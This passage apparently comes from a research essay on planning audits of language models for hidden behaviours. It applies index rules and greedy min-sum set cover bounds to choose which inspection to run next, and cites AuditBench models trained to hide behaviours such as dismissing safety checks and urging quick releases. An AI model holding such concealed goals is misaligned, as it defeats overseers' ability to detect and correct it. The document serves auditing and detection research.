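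Such a look can take a lot of compute. When Kane and colleagues applied the method to seven AuditBench models, they trained each model and a control at seven fractions with five random seeds, for a total of 70 training runs per hypothesis. An auditor could save compute by using only the fractions that worked best, around 10% to 20%, and by reusing the control results in later audits. The method separated all seven models from the control, but the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, so the result probably overstates $q$. They also didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

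Hypotheses can overlap too. In the AuditBench experiment, the training examples showed behaviours related to the hidden one rather than the hidden behaviour itself. The examples used to test a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing models quickly. A test that can detect related behaviours is useful, but if it fails, several hypotheses become less probable at once.

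### Recomputing the gain from each look

When overlap remains, the auditor can list the possible situations and calculate directly what each look would add. A situation specifies where the trace is readable and which looks would detect it. After every failure, the auditor removes the situations in which that look would have succeeded, then chooses the look with the highest ratio of

$$\frac{\text{probability that this look succeeds, given all past failures}}{\text{cost of the look}}.$$

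This is the index rule when there is no overlap. Otherwise it is a *greedy* rule, meaning that it makes the best immediate choice, and it no longer guarantees the lowest expected cost.

*Approximating Min-sum Set Cover* (Feige, Lovász and Tetali, 2002) gives an example that translates easily into an audit. Suppose eight traces are equally likely, detection is perfect and all looks cost the same. Look U finds traces 1 to 4. Four other looks find two traces each: V1 finds 1 and 5, V2 finds 2 and 6, V3 finds 3 and 7, and V4 finds 4 and 8. The best plan starts with U and takes 2.25 looks on average, while using only the V looks takes 2.5.

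Adding three more equally likely traces, each of which needs its own look, changes the best order for finding the first eight. The greedy rule still starts with U and takes 39/11, or 3.55, looks on average. The best plan skips U, makes the four V looks and then the other three, and takes 38/11, or 3.45. Starting with U delays the three extra traces by one look, because all four V looks are still needed to find one new trace each. The extra traces affect the best order even though they share no looks with the first eight. This rules out an index calculated separately for each part, as switching costs do.

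### How far the greedy order can be from the best

The loss in that example is under 3%, and there is a limit on how large such a loss can be. In *min-sum set cover*, each look covers a known set of items, and the aim is to minimise the average time at which an item is first covered. Feige and colleagues prove that the greedy order never takes more than four times as long as the best order, and that guaranteeing any smaller factor is NP-hard. *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026) still gives four as the best possible factor.

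The proof uses a picture much like Black's. Suppose $R_i$ items remain uncovered before step $i$ of the greedy order, and this step covers $X_i$ of them. Each step adds one unit of waiting for every item still uncovered, so the total waiting time is the sum of the $R_i$. The proof divides the $R_i$ units at step $i$ equally among the $X_i$ items covered there, so each gets a "price" of $R_i/X_i$.

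The first chart has one bar for each item, in the order the greedy plan covers them. Each bar's height is the item's price, and the total area is the greedy plan's total waiting time. The second chart is for the best plan, and each bar's height is the number of the step that covers the item. We then halve the greedy chart's width and height and align its right edge with the right edge of the second chart.

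The shrunken greedy chart fits inside the best plan's chart because the greedy rule chose the look that covered the most items, so no look can cover more than $X_i$ of the $R_i$ remaining items. In $R_i/(2X_i)$ steps, the best plan can therefore cover at most half of them, so at least $R_i/2$ bars in its chart must be taller than $R_i/(2X_i)$. The shrunken greedy chart has a quarter of its original area, so the original has at most four times the area of the best plan's chart.

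In an audit, the items are the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities, and looks have different costs. According to *A Local Search Algorithm for the Min-Sum Submodular Cover Problem* (2022), Matthew Streeter and Daniel Golovin gave the first proof of the factor of four for a broader class of problems. Happach, Hellerstein and Lidbetter (2020), in *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems*, show that the factor also holds with unequal costs and weights if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate looks and the probability of success is *submodular*. Submodular means that the probability of success a look adds, calculated before the search starts, is never larger when the look follows other looks.

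The second condition holds in a search that stops at the first success. A look adds only the situations that earlier looks would have missed, and making more looks first can't increase the number of those situations. *Multi-Agent Discrete Search with Limited Visibility* (2017) proves the same property for several searchers whose detection probabilities differ from place to place. The condition holds whether or not misses are independent, as long as the auditor uses their joint probabilities to calculate the gains.

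Set-up costs violate the first condition, but a more general theorem by Happach and colleagues covers them. At each step, the auditor must choose the set of looks with the highest ratio of added probability to added cost, rather than the best single look. If cells overlap, that set may include looks from several groups. If the auditor can only find a set whose ratio is within a factor $\alpha$ of the highest, the guarantee weakens from a factor of 4 to $4\alpha$. When looks share costs but the cells don't overlap, *On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling* (2016) gives a method that stays within a factor of two of the optimum. None of these results covers switching costs, which make the cost of a set of looks depend on their order.

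The guarantee also assumes that the auditor has the right probabilities. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) explains how errors in them affect a greedy rule. If the probability assigned to every situation is between half and twice its true value, the ratio between two calculated gains can be wrong by a factor of up to four. The guarantee would then be a factor of 16, which is too weak to be reassuring.

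That work also studies plans that respond to partial results, such as a feature that hints at the behaviour without identifying it. Its guarantees require that the expected gain from a look never rises as results come in. Ordinary search violates this condition if the gain is the chance of finding the target. With two equally likely cells and perfect detection, a failure in one raises the chance of success in the other from 0.5 to 1. The set-cover result doesn't have this problem because it uses a fixed order and calculates every gain from the initial probabilities. An auditor who follows up hints would need another measure of progress, and the factor of four doesn't automatically apply.

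The factor of four is also a worst case, approached only in very large problems. Feige and colleagues use a construction to show that the factor can't be improved. With eight looks, it makes the greedy order about 1.5 times as slow as a better one, and reaching a factor of three would take thousands of looks. An auditor with a handful of groups can compare every reasonable order by computer instead of relying on the guarantee.

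A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no published audit that used the index rule to choose what to inspect, although it could have missed audits described elsewhere. Ranking components by attribution scores is the nearest equivalent, but it usually starts from a behaviour someone has already observed. Kane and colleagues test separate hypotheses, as the rule would require, but their experiments measure whether a test works and don't address which hypothesis to test first.
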